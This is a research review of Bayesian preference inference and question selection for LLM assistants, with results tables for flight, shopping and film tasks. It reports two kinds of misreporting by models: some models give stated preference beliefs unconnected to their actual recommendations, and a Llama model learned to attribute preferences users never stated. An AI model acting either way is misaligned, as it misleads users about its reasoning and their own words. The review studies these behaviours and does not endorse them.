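However, expected utility depends on the scale of each candidate's weights, which choices may not reveal. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on averaging over possible utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented. Suppose the list gave candidate A weights of (−3, 0) instead of (−1, 0). A user who always takes their favourite would make the same choices either way. But with the same probabilities, P would have an expected utility of −1.06 and Q −1.09, so the recommendation would change to P. The flight task has this problem too, because in each of its 80 pairs of duplicate candidates, one member has twice as much effect on the average as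 the other. Counting votes avoids the problem because it uses only each candidate's ranking of the options.

The 53.5% for P is also correct only if the user always picks the option they prefer, whereas the calculation behind this belief allows for mistakes. With β = 5, a user with A's preferences would pick P only 62% of the time, because P is barely better for them. Users with the other preferences would pick Q 73% to 95% of the time. Averaged over the belief, the user picks Q with a probability of 57%, even though P is more likely to be their favourite.

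An assistant should also use that average to decide how confident to be. Applying the softmax to the expected utilities, which is how Tsvilodub and colleagues define the ideal assistant's choice probabilities, can overstate confidence because it allows for slips by the user but not for doubt about what the user wants. In this example it gives Q 60%, which is close to the average. But suppose the belief is 80% that the user strongly prefers one flight and 20% that they strongly prefer the other, with a utility gap of 1 in each case and β = 10. Averaging the choice probabilities gives the first flight 80%, while applying the softmax to the expected utilities, which differ by 0.6, gives it 99.8%.

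### Asking a language model for its beliefs

A separate program can apply any of these rules to a belief that the LLM supplies. Qiu and colleagues tried this on the flight task. The LLM inferred the user's preferences from the session, and a program used the Bayesian Assistant's rule to choose the flight.

After each round, the simulated user asks the LLM to rate the user's preference for each of the four features, one at a time, from 1 to 5. For price, 1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, 3 means no strong preference and 5 means a strong preference for expensive ones. These questions are on a side branch so that the answers never enter the session.

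The researchers used two methods to turn the answers into probabilities. With the open models, they took the probability the model gave each of the five digits as its next word and rescaled these to sum to one, a method they call scoring. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro don't expose those probabilities, so the researchers asked these models to state a percentage for each rating. A reply of 70% for rating 1, 10% for 2, 15% for 3, 5% for 4 and 0% for 5 corresponds to an average weight of −0.725 on price.

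Multiplying the four distributions gives a belief over complete sets of weights that treats the features as independent. This doesn't affect the recommendations, because they use average weights, and each feature's average depends only on its own distribution. Independence would matter if the program instead chose the option most likely to be the user's favorite.

The method of asking made more difference. With Gemma 2 9B, the outside rule was right 48% of the time when it used beliefs obtained by scoring and 41% when it used stated percentages. The two closed models had to state percentages, so their results may understate what they had inferred.

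### Accuracy with an outside rule

The table gives accuracy after five rounds. "Agreement" is how often the two methods recommended the same flight.

| Model | Direct prediction | Belief-based prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |

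Four of the five models did 6 to 11 percentage points better when a program chose the flight. Qwen did slightly worse, performing at chance level.

The agreement figures are surprisingly low. Random choices would agree a third of the time, so Llama's stated beliefs had almost nothing to do with its recommendations. Qwen's 21% is below chance, so its stated beliefs favored a different flight from the one it picked more often than chance would predict. If a user had asked one of these models why it recommended a flight, it might have given a sensible account of the user's preferences that played no part in the choice.

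The human participants were also inconsistent. Their ratings of the user's preferences agreed with their recommendations 42% of the time. Belief-based prediction didn't help them. It scored 45%, against 47% for their own picks, though the two scores come from different sets of flights.

Gemma's stated beliefs were also fragile. Belief-based accuracy fell from 48% to 39% when Qiu and colleagues gave the flight features as plain numbers, and it fell by the same amount when the session history contained only correct recommendations. After 30 rounds it was 43%, lower than after five, whereas a real posterior would have improved with the extra evidence. In one session that they examined closely, Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already ruled out.

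### Inference and use

Recommending a flight requires inferring what the user wants and then applying that to the options. The outside rule makes it possible to study these two steps separately. The rule is right 81% of the time with the exact belief and 48% of the time with Gemma's stated belief. The 33-point gap comes from errors in Gemma's inference, or at least in its report of what it had inferred.

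Gemma failed at the second step. It scored only 38% even with the Bayesian Assistant's belief in its prompt, written as a percentage for each rating of each feature. When Qiu and colleagues then prompted Gemma for its beliefs and applied the outside rule, accuracy rose to 62%. So Gemma could report much of the information but failed to use it when choosing a flight. Better inference alone would hardly have improved its recommendations.

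The percentages in the prompt determine the average weights almost exactly, so a program that copied them would have scored about 81%. Gemma scored 62%, losing 19 points by restating numbers it had been given. A developer who already has a good belief should pass it directly to the decision rule rather than through a model like Gemma.

Writing Gemma's stated belief into the prompt had a similar effect. Belief-based accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, while direct accuracy stayed at 38%. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two kinds of prediction for Gemma and Llama, but not for Qwen.

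### Stated beliefs and decisions in newer models

More recent work suggests that the strongest models act much more consistently on what they believe. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) gave LLMs patient descriptions from four medical settings, then asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and a decision in a separate one. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about whether a patient is ill, the decision should add no information. Suppose a model gives each patient in a large group a 30% chance of illness and decides to treat some of them. If the treated patients are ill more often than the rest, the model used information it left out of its stated probability.

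Yamin and colleagues found that a model's stated probabilities leave out some of its information, though only a little for the strongest models. An outside rule can use only what the model states, so it can't use the rest.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases. They did this for kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to questions they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. These models also came close to following a fixed threshold, acting when the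 inferred belief was above it and not otherwise.

Weaker models were less predictable and more easily swayed by wording. They often responded differently to three equivalent instructions: to act when the probability exceeds one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and to accept a bet at two-to-one odds.

The gap that Qiu and colleagues found has therefore probably narrowed since Gemma 2, though neither of the newer studies measures it directly. Their unknowns are single yes-or-no facts, while a flight assistant has to apply several uncertain weights to several options at once.

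### A statistical default with a language-model override

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, June 2026) describes a design that takes most choices away from the LLM. It studies personal agents, which run on a user's own computer and call outside tools. Often several tools can do the same job. If the user says "Order me a cappuccino", six coffee-ordering tools might all work, and the right one is the one the user prefers.

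The agent handles each request in three steps. An LLM first decides which domain the request belongs to, such as shopping or travel. A small local program then picks a tool from that domain based on the user's past reactions. Finally, the LLM checks only whether the request names a particular tool. If it does, the agent uses that tool; otherwise, it uses the local program's choice. Only the local program learns from the user's response.

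The local program isn't a full belief tracker, because it has no list of candidate preference models. In its simpler version it is a table of how often each tool has succeeded. The better version, LinUCB, predicts each tool's success from features of the request and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = θ · φ + α × √(φᵀ A⁻¹ φ)

Here φ describes the request and the tool, θ holds the estimated weights, A grows with the number of observations, and α sets the size of the bonus. The first term works like a posterior mean and the second like a posterior standard deviation. Choosing the tool with the highest score is another decision rule. It favours tools with little data, so it explores as Thompson sampling does, but without random draws. Exploration matters here because the user reacts only to the tool the agent chose.

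Gan and colleagues tested the design on 60 tools in ten domains, with 50 simulated users making 500 requests each. Some users had one favourite tool per domain, and others had mixed habits, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. One request in ten named a tool other than the user's usual one. The table gives percentage accuracy on new requests.

| Design | Qwen3-30B, one favourite | Qwen3-30B, mixed habits | GPT-5.2, one favourite | GPT-5.2, mixed habits |
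|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without history | 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.8 |
| LLM with the user's full record in the prompt | 53.4 | 32.9 | 64.8 | 38.6 |
| LLM with LinUCB's probabilities in the prompt | 34.1 | 26.4 | 53.1 | 35.0 |
| LinUCB alone | 80.4 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 40.3 |
| LinUCB with LLM override | 84.3 | 46.2 | 86.9 | 47.3 |

The override design was the most accurate in all four columns and with a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of its advantage comes from letting the local program decide, and the override adds 4 to 7 points by catching requests that name a tool. No design can score very high on users with mixed habits, because their choices are partly random.

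The third row shows the same failure as Gemma's in a much newer model, GPT-5.2. LinUCB identified the user's favourite tool in 94% of cases, but GPT-5.2 chose correctly only 53% of the time when it read LinUCB's probabilities.

Gan and colleagues tested whether better prompting would fix this. Using Qwen3-30B and users with mixed habits, they presented the same information as percentages, raw counts and verbal grades such as "strongly preferred". They also tried the percentages with a strict instruction to pick the top-ranked tool unless the request named another. When the request named no tool, the model picked a tool other than the top-ranked one between 61% and 87% of the time. It was right 41% to 46% of the time when it followed the ranking and 12% to 17% when it didn't. With the strict instruction, it still picked a different tool 69% of the time, and it became worse at following requests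 that did name a tool. These prompts all asked for only the answer, which left the model little room to reason, so a current reasoning model might well follow the ranking.

The design also depends on requests that give no clue about which tool the user wants. Gan and colleagues relaxed this by replacing some of the ordinary requests with ones that describe the right tool's special abilities without naming it:

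| Requests with a hint | LinUCB with override | LLM without history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| One third | 50.8% | 48.6% |
| Two thirds | 55.6% | 70.4% |
| All | 62.5% | 93.4% |

Once most requests contain hints, an LLM that knows nothing about the user does far better. The override doesn't help because it responds only to a tool's name, so what the LLM understands from the rest of the request goes unused.

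Bayes' rule offers a less rigid way to combine the user's history with the current request. Suppose the history gives one tool a 60% probability and another 40%, and an LLM judges the request's wording to be three times as likely from someone who wants the second. Multiplying the probabilities by these likelihoods and normalizing raises the second tool's probability to 67%. The local program would still make the choice, but a hint in the request could change it even if the hint doesn't name a tool. The result would depend on the LLM's likelihoods being roughly right, a dependence that Gan and colleagues' yes-or-no question avoids.

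## Choosing questions that reduce uncertainty

In the last section's example, the tracker assigned almost equal probability to the user preferring flight P and preferring flight Q. The assistant could ask a question instead of guessing. An explicit belief helps here too, because a program can use it to calculate in advance how much each possible question is likely to reveal.

### Entropy and expected information gain

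The standard measure of how uncertain a belief is, entropy, has the bit as its unit:

H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) × log₂ P(θ)

A belief that is certain of one candidate has an entropy of 0 bits. An even split between two candidates has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even split among four has 2 bits. The belief in the worked example gives candidates A to D probabilities of 0.535, 0.008, 0.116 and 0.341, so its entropy is 1.43 bits.

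The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

Here q is the question and the sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose the assistant asks "P or Q?" and the user always names their true favourite. If they say P, only A is left and the entropy drops to 0. If they say Q, that leaves B at 2%, C at 25% and D at 73%, with an entropy of 0.93 bits. The probability of that answer is 46.5%, so the average remaining entropy is 0.43 bits and the question gains 0.996 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a question with two possible answers.

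Now suppose flight R has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.5, and flight S has a price of 0.9 and a duration of 0.4. Only B prefers S. The assistant can already be 99% sure of the answer, so asking "R or S?" gains just 0.07 bits.

The same quantity can be written in terms of the answers:

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ P(θ) × H(y | θ, q)

The first term measures how unpredictable the user's answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the assistant knew the user's preferences. If users always answer according to their preferences, the second term is zero, so the best question with two possible answers is the one whose answers are closest to equally likely.

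When users sometimes make mistakes, a question that splits the candidates evenly may still provide little information. With the softmax likelihood and β = 5, asking "P or Q?" gains only 0.14 bits, because a user with A's preferences would often say Q by mistake. Two invented flights, one with a price of 0.4 and the longest possible duration and the other with a price of 0.65 and the shortest, divide the candidates in the same way but gain 0.31 bits, because every candidate has a clearer favourite. An assistant can therefore learn more by asking about hypothetical flights than about those on sale.

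### Prompting a language model to ask

The simple alternative is to tell an LLM to ask good questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. In different versions, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for people to judge. It then used the transcript to predict their judgments on new cases.

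The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote their own instructions instead of being interviewed. The interviews led to better predictions than the written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons, perhaps partly because people describe their own preferences badly. For example, one participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions.

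GATE has no explicit belief, so nothing stops the LLM from asking a question whose answer it could work out. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a version of the game Battleship where players can ask yes-or-no questions about hidden ships. It found that 14.6% of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's could reveal nothing new. Having the LLM propose several questions and a program pick the one with the highest EIG almost eliminated the problem. But GPT-5 played at least as well as the average person without this help, so a tracker can add less when the LLM is strong.

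### OPEN

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divided the work between GPT-4 and a Bayesian model. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 first reads a description of the task, such as recommending news articles. It then lists ten relevant features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The prior for each feature's weight is a bell curve centred on zero, wider for features that GPT-4 ranks higher.

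Each question asks the user to compare two articles, each with two of the ten features. There are only 45 such articles and 990 pairs of them, so a program can calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of every pair and choose the highest. GPT-4 then phrases the question and writes an example article for each side. After the user answers, the program reweights a set of particles using a logistic likelihood. To keep the weight from collapsing onto a few particles, it then fits a normal distribution to the reweighted set and draws new particles from it.

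Handa and colleagues tested this with 39 to 48 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. The score rewarded systems for improving their predictions quickly.

When the Bayesian model made the predictions, OPEN's questions worked better than two-way questions that GPT-4 chose itself. The Bayesian model also made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same answers, and the full system scored highest. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did far better than two-way questions, including those OPEN had selected for their EIG. OPEN's tracker could not use open-ended answers, which can say more than a choice between two options. *GuessingGame* (2025) also found that open-ended questions yield more information than yes-or-no ones.

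OPEN also depends on GPT-4 listing the right features. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) reimplemented OPEN with GPT-5.4 mini and compared it with their own system on choosing among 75 investment portfolios. The table shows regret, the utility lost by not recommending the best portfolio, after five questions.

| System | Regret |
|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.560 |
| GUIDE with two-way questions only | 0.233 |
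| … plus a prior from survey data | 0.237 |
| … plus a search for what matters to this investor | 0.042 |
| … plus other types of question | 0.038 |

Most of the improvement came from describing preferences in better terms, and very little from asking a wider range of questions. The test favoured GUIDE because the simulated investors' utilities were weighted sums of the same portfolio features that GUIDE uses. Even so, its advantage over prompting Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 mini to ask questions was modest. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five types of investor and was only competitive for the other three.

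### BED-LLM

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) does not use a feature list. In its film test, each candidate preference model is a paragraph about a person's taste. Before each of five questions, the LLM writes at least five such paragraphs based on the conversation so far. It then estimates how probable each of the user's earlier answers would be given each paragraph, and the program drops any paragraph for which one of those probabilities is below 20%. The remaining paragraphs get equal weight, so the method is closer to elimination than to a full Bayesian update.

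The LLM next proposes eight multiple-choice questions and estimates how likely each answer is under each paragraph. The program puts these probabilities into the second EIG formula and asks the question with the highest result.

Several earlier methods left out that formula's second term. Choudhury and colleagues show why this is a mistake, using the example of asking about a user's favourite ice cream when the goal is to learn their taste in films. The answer is hard to predict, so the first term is high. But it would be just as hard to predict if the user's taste in films were fully known, so the second term is equally high and the EIG is zero.

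They tested the separate parts of the method on the game 20 Questions. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask questions | 45% | 45% |
| Prompted to reason before asking | 62% | 63% |
| LLM picks from the same candidate questions | 70% | 50% |
| First term of the formula only | 88% | 64% |
| Full EIG, without checking against earlier answers | 25% | 52% |
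| Full method | 93% | 86% |

The fifth row shows how much a rule for choosing questions depends on the quality of the belief. GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted what it had already been told. On animals, choosing questions to distinguish between these hypotheses worked worse than simple prompting.

For the film test, OpenAI's o3 turned 200 real people's film ratings into written profiles, and an LLM answered questions as each person. After every answer, the system recommended ten films, and the same LLM scored them against the profile. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from prompting alone, but prompting came closer to matching it than in 20 Questions. Most questions about films reveal something about a person's taste, so there is less to gain from choosing carefully. Using only the first term of the formula was no better than prompting.

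The method is also slower than prompting. With Qwen 2.5 72B, 100 games of 20 Questions about animals took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for prompting.

### Learning which preferences go together

Bose and colleagues start from complete preference profiles of earlier users. Each profile records how a person likes problems explained, with ratings on criteria such as humour, formality and the use of examples. For each criterion, they fit a Bayesian linear regression that predicts a user's rating from their ratings on the other criteria. The whole model has about 12,000 parameters.

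A new user typically cares about only two to four of 15 possible criteria, and the system may ask about five. After each answer, it updates its predictions for all the criteria it hasn't asked about. One version of the question rule picks the criterion whose answer should most reduce uncertainty in the other predictions, and another picks the criterion with the most uncertain rating. In one example, a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, so the system asks next about formal definitions. If a user likes the conversational tone, the system asks about humour instead.

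GPT-4.1 then writes a reply based on the predicted profile and judges how well the reply suits the user. In the table, a reply written with no knowledge of the user's preferences scores 0, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B prompted to ask five questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
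| The same model trained by trial and error | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average earlier user, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Bose and colleagues' tracker, five questions | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Most of the tracker's large lead over prompting comes from earlier users' data, which the prompted model didn't have. Assuming that every user is average scores 72 to 82 without asking any questions, and asking five adds only 4 to 6 points. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small, old model.

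Choosing the questions well added even less. On the judge's five-point scale, asking about randomly selected criteria scored 0.01 below the best rule for choosing questions in each subject, which is no more than the normal variation between runs. Bose and colleagues estimate from how scores rose with each question that adaptive selection saves about one question out of six. Most of the benefit comes from the correlations between criteria, because almost any answer provides information about the other criteria.

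### Information that doesn't change the recommendation

EIG gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the user. Suppose flights R and S are the only ones on sale. Asking "P or Q?" still gains 0.996 bits, but the assistant will recommend R whatever the user answers, because A, C and D all prefer it. Asking "R or S?" gains only 0.07 bits, but the answer could change the recommendation. Even so, neither question is worth asking. The probability that S is better for the user is 0.8%, and it would be better by only 0.1 in utility, so the expected benefit of asking "R or S?" is 0.0008.

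If P and Q are on sale, asking which one the user prefers is worth much more. Without asking, the assistant would recommend Q, which has the higher expected utility, but there is a 53.5% chance that P would give the user 0.1 more utility. The expected benefit of asking is therefore 0.054, or about $27 on a price scale that spans $500. Asking makes sense if the user would pay less than that to avoid answering.

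Some newer systems measure how much a question reveals about quantities more directly tied to the decision. GUIDE scores a question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, rather than about the weights. *VISTA* (2026) estimates what each survey answer would reveal about the particular answers it needs to predict. Neither measure accounts for how bad a wrong recommendation would be. Asking more questions can also make recommendations worse. GUIDE's regret rose from 0.038 after five questions to 0.081 after fifteen, while the version limited to two-way questions ended at 0.027. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that some later questions looked informative but disturbed a belief that was already accurate.

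### The user's effort

An assistant needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Li and colleagues define the goal of questioning as a trade-off between the user's time and effort and the accuracy of the resulting predictions, but their experiments gave everyone five minutes. Grand and colleagues' Battleship program asks a question only if the answer should raise the chance that its next shot hits, after a discount for waiting. *VISTA* stops when the best remaining question would reveal only a small fraction of what the best first question did.

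Questions with the same EIG can also take very different amounts of effort to answer. *Game of Thought* (2026) reports that LLMs told to split the possibilities evenly sometimes asked whether an item's name began with a letter from A to M. That question is awkward for a person, though it may be efficient for a computer. In Handa and colleagues' study, people answered OPEN's questions much less successfully when they saw the raw feature lists instead of GPT-4's wording. With GPT-4's wording, they found OPEN about as demanding as the other methods.

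### Simulated users

Of the three systems, only OPEN was tested on real people. BED-LLM relies on an LLM's estimate of how a person with given tastes would answer. If the same LLM plays the user, those estimates will be unusually accurate, and the test will overstate how well the method works. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also paired LLMs from different families, and BED-LLM's advantage on films was clearest in those tests. This is reassuring, but the simulated users still answered from tidy written profiles, and nobody checked the recommendations against the real people's ratings.

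A simulated user who is too cooperative can also hide a model's bad questions. Bose and colleagues trained one version of Llama with a simulated user who elaborated on each answer. The model learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never stated, and the simulated user went along with it. Their main tests used a less talkative simulated user who still answered consistently. How far to trust a simulated user also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate their participants well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions.

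## Training a language model to imitate the belief tracker

The trackers described so far run alongside the LLM whenever somebody uses the assistant. A developer can instead use the tracker only during training. The tracker recommends flights to simulated users, the developer fine-tunes an LLM to give the same recommendations, and the LLM then works alone. Unlike the tracker, the LLM can attempt tasks for which nobody could write down the candidate preference models. That only helps if it has learned something about inferring preferences, and not just which flights to recommend.

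### Two kinds of training dialogue

Qiu and colleagues generated ten dialogues for each of the 624 simulated users in their flight task, or 6,240 in all. Like a test session, each dialogue has five rounds, with feedback from the user after each recommendation.

In oracle teaching, the assistant in these dialogues knows the user's preferences and always names the right flight. In Bayesian teaching, the assistant is the Bayesian Assistant, which names its best guess given the user's earlier choices and is wrong about 40% of the time.

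The LLM learns by predicting the next word, as in its original training, but only the assistant's replies count towards the loss. The replies are identical apart from the flight number, so the loss for one dialogue is essentially:

loss = −Σ log p(fᵢ | dialogue up to round i), summed over the five rounds

Here fᵢ is the flight the teacher named in round i, and p is the probability the LLM assigned to that flight. The LLM is never given the user's weights or the tracker's belief.

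Qiu and colleagues trained each of three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, three times with each teacher. One pass through the data took about an hour on four GPUs and updated the model's parameters only about 49 times, with 128 dialogues per update.

| Model | Training | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% |
| | Oracle | 50% | 61% |
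| | Bayesian | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36% | 38% |
| | Oracle | 48% | 62% |
| | Bayesian | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 37% |
| | Oracle | 43% | 53% |
| | Bayesian | 55% | 68% |
| Bayesian Assistant | | 58% | 81% |

Models trained either way improve as they see more choices, but those trained with Bayesian teaching score 13 to 15 points higher after five rounds. Gemma and Llama almost match the tracker after one choice but are 5 or 6 points behind after five. They seem to have learned to interpret a single choice better than they learned to combine several.

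A further test with Gemma supports the same conclusion. Qiu and colleagues selected sets of flights in which the user's choice would reveal more than usual about their preferences. With these sets, the tracker's final accuracy rose to almost 100%, while the untrained Gemma did not improve. Both trained versions improved with more informative choices up to a point, but the oracle-trained version levelled off sooner.

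### Why a teacher that is often wrong works better

The LLM learns more from the tracker's best guesses, which are sometimes wrong, than from correct answers. This seems odd, but Van Steenkiste and Linzen suggest that copying the guesses teaches the LLM to maintain uncertainty. Each label is a single flight number with no confidence attached, though, so the LLM could learn about uncertainty only indirectly, from how the labels vary between similar dialogues.

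A simpler explanation is that the tracker's labels are more predictable. In the earlier example with flights P and Q, 53.5% of users with the observed history would prefer P, but the tracker recommends Q because it has the higher expected utility. Suppose 1,000 training dialogues reached this point. The oracle teacher would recommend P in about 535 and Q in about 465, depending on preferences not shown to the LLM. The Bayesian teacher would recommend Q in all 1,000.

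With unlimited data, the oracle's variable labels would do no harm. Average log-loss is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities, so an oracle-trained LLM would learn to give P 53.5%. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) describes next-word training under log-loss as a way of estimating such probabilities. An LLM that had learned them perfectly could always recommend the option most likely to be the user's favourite, and would then match users at least as often as the Bayesian Assistant does.

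Variation in the oracle's labels matters when data is limited. Suppose one flight has a 60% chance of being the user's favourite and another has 40%. If eleven oracle dialogues reach this point, the less likely flight will be the more common label about a quarter of the time. The tracker gives the same label all eleven times. Real dialogues almost never repeat exactly, but the same problem arises when the LLM generalises from similar ones.

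The Bayesian teacher's useful labels come from the rounds after the first. Before the user's first choice, the teacher's average weight on every feature is zero, because for each user who likes a feature there is another who dislikes it equally. All three flights then have an expected utility of zero, so the first recommendation is arbitrary.

Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations on Gemma. The first was that wrong answers of any kind help by stopping the model from fitting the training data too closely. To test this, they replaced 40% of the recommendations in the oracle dialogues with random wrong flights. Gemma trained on these dialogues reached 45% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 61% when trained on the clean ones. The tracker's mistakes must therefore help in a way that random mistakes don't.

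In clean oracle dialogues the assistant is never wrong, so they contain no examples of a user correcting a recommendation, although users will often correct the LLM once it is in use. The noisy dialogues contain many corrections but still produced a worse model. Practice with corrections is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of Bayesian teaching, though the harm from the noise could have hidden some benefit from the corrections.

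The size of the drop supports the explanation based on predictable labels. Even in the noisy dialogues, the right flight was three times as common as either wrong one (60% against 20%), so a model with enough data would have learned to rank it first. With 6,240 dialogues, Gemma mostly failed to do so. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from training on more examples, which fits this explanation less well, because extra data should help if noisy labels are the problem. A direct test would be to train on ten times as many oracle dialogues and check whether the gap closes.

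The other explanation they tested was that the tracker passes on a correct prior. Its uniform prior exactly matches the population of simulated users, which could give Bayesian teaching an unfair advantage, so they also trained Gemma to imitate trackers with two other priors.

| Teacher's prior | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma's own stated expectations | 51% | 71% |
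| The opposite of Gemma's expectations | 50% | 66% |

The right prior raises the score by up to 10 points, but even a model trained to imitate the tracker with the worst prior scored higher than one trained to imitate the oracle, which scored 61%.

If predictable labels help, a developer could go further and train on the whole distribution. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for questions such as how strong an athlete is, given a few match results. An LLM wrote the scenarios and turned each one into a small probabilistic program, and running the program gave a posterior over answers from 0 to 100. They then trained small models to reproduce the posterior by minimising:

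loss = −Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ

Here pₖ is the posterior probability of answer k and p̂ₖ is the model's probability for it. Training on the full posterior worked better than training on its average alone. They also point out that single outcomes drawn from the program are noisier labels than posteriors, but much easier to produce. In the flight example, a posterior label would give P a 53.5% chance of being the favourite, a probability that neither of Qiu and colleagues' teachers provides.

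### Hotels and shopping

Qiu and colleagues next tested the flight-trained models on two tasks they hadn't trained for. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but its features are distance to the centre, price, rating and amenities. The shopping task uses real products with written descriptions, and each user wants a product with a few particular attributes, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The table's upper bound for hotels is the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy. No exact tracker exists for shopping, so that upper bound comes from training the same LLM directly on shopping dialogues.

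| Task | Model | No training | Oracle | Bayesian | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| | Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| | Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| | Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| | Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

The Bayesian-trained models score 9 or 10 points lower on hotels than on flights, but still do far better than the untrained ones. They also do better than the oracle-trained models on flights with two to eight features, including some features that never appeared in training, such as the number of checked bags.

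The shopping results matter more because the method is meant for tasks like shopping. Training on flights closes between half and two thirds of the gap between the untrained models and those trained directly on shopping. Bayesian teaching clearly beats oracle teaching for Gemma and Llama, but the 3-point difference for Qwen isn't statistically significant.

Direct training has its biggest advantage early on. After one choice, the directly trained Gemma is right 76% of the time and the flight-trained one 59%, a gap of 17 points that shrinks to 11 after five choices. This suggests that the flight-trained model lacks knowledge of the shop, such as which attributes users tend to want, more than it lacks skill at learning from choices. Flight dialogues cost almost nothing to generate, but a company that already has shopping dialogues would do better to train on those.

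Even the shopping task resembles the flight task in form. In both, the user sees a few options and says which one they pick, for five rounds. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program on three more varied puzzles: working out a hidden logic circuit, learning somebody's taste in films, and guessing a secret word. When they trained the model on two of the puzzles and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model. Qiu and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the skill carries over to new products and features, but they don't establish a general ability to reason from evidence.

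### Stated preferences after training

Before training, the LLMs did better when a program turned their stated beliefs into a recommendation than when they chose a flight themselves. The next table shows the same comparison after training. Agreement is how often the two methods picked the same flight.

| Model | Training | Direct prediction | Belief-based prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
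| Gemma | Oracle | 61% | 64% | 76% |
| | Bayesian | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| Llama | Oracle | 62% | 66% | 77% |
| | Bayesian | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen | Oracle | 53% | 36% | 36% |
| | Bayesian | 68% | 36% | 35% |

For Gemma and Llama, training on recommendations also made the stated beliefs much more accurate, even though the training dialogues contain no preference ratings. After oracle teaching, belief-based prediction is still slightly more accurate than direct prediction. After Bayesian teaching, direct prediction is more accurate by 3 or 4 points, so putting an inference into words now loses more accuracy than the outside rule adds.

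Qwen's stated beliefs remain useless. Despite its 68% accuracy, if asked why it recommended a flight, it would give an answer with almost no connection to the recommendation.

Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma to state preferences. After each round, they gave it the tracker's most probable candidate, written as a rating for each feature.

| Gemma trained on | Direct prediction | Belief-based prediction |
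|---|---|---|
| The tracker's recommendations | 76% | 72% |
| The tracker's estimated preferences | 55% | 79% |
| Both | 78% | 79% |

Training on preferences alone brings belief-based prediction within 2 points of the tracker's 81% but leaves direct prediction at 55%. The model learns to infer what the user wants but doesn't fully learn to act on it. Training on both produces a model that recommends well and can describe the user reasonably well, which makes it the most attractive of the three for a real assistant.

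### Users who make mistakes

The simulated users in these tests always take their favourite flight. Qiu and colleagues also tested users who sometimes pick another flight. When these users' error rates were between 10% and 60%, the Bayesian-trained Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant it was trained to imitate.

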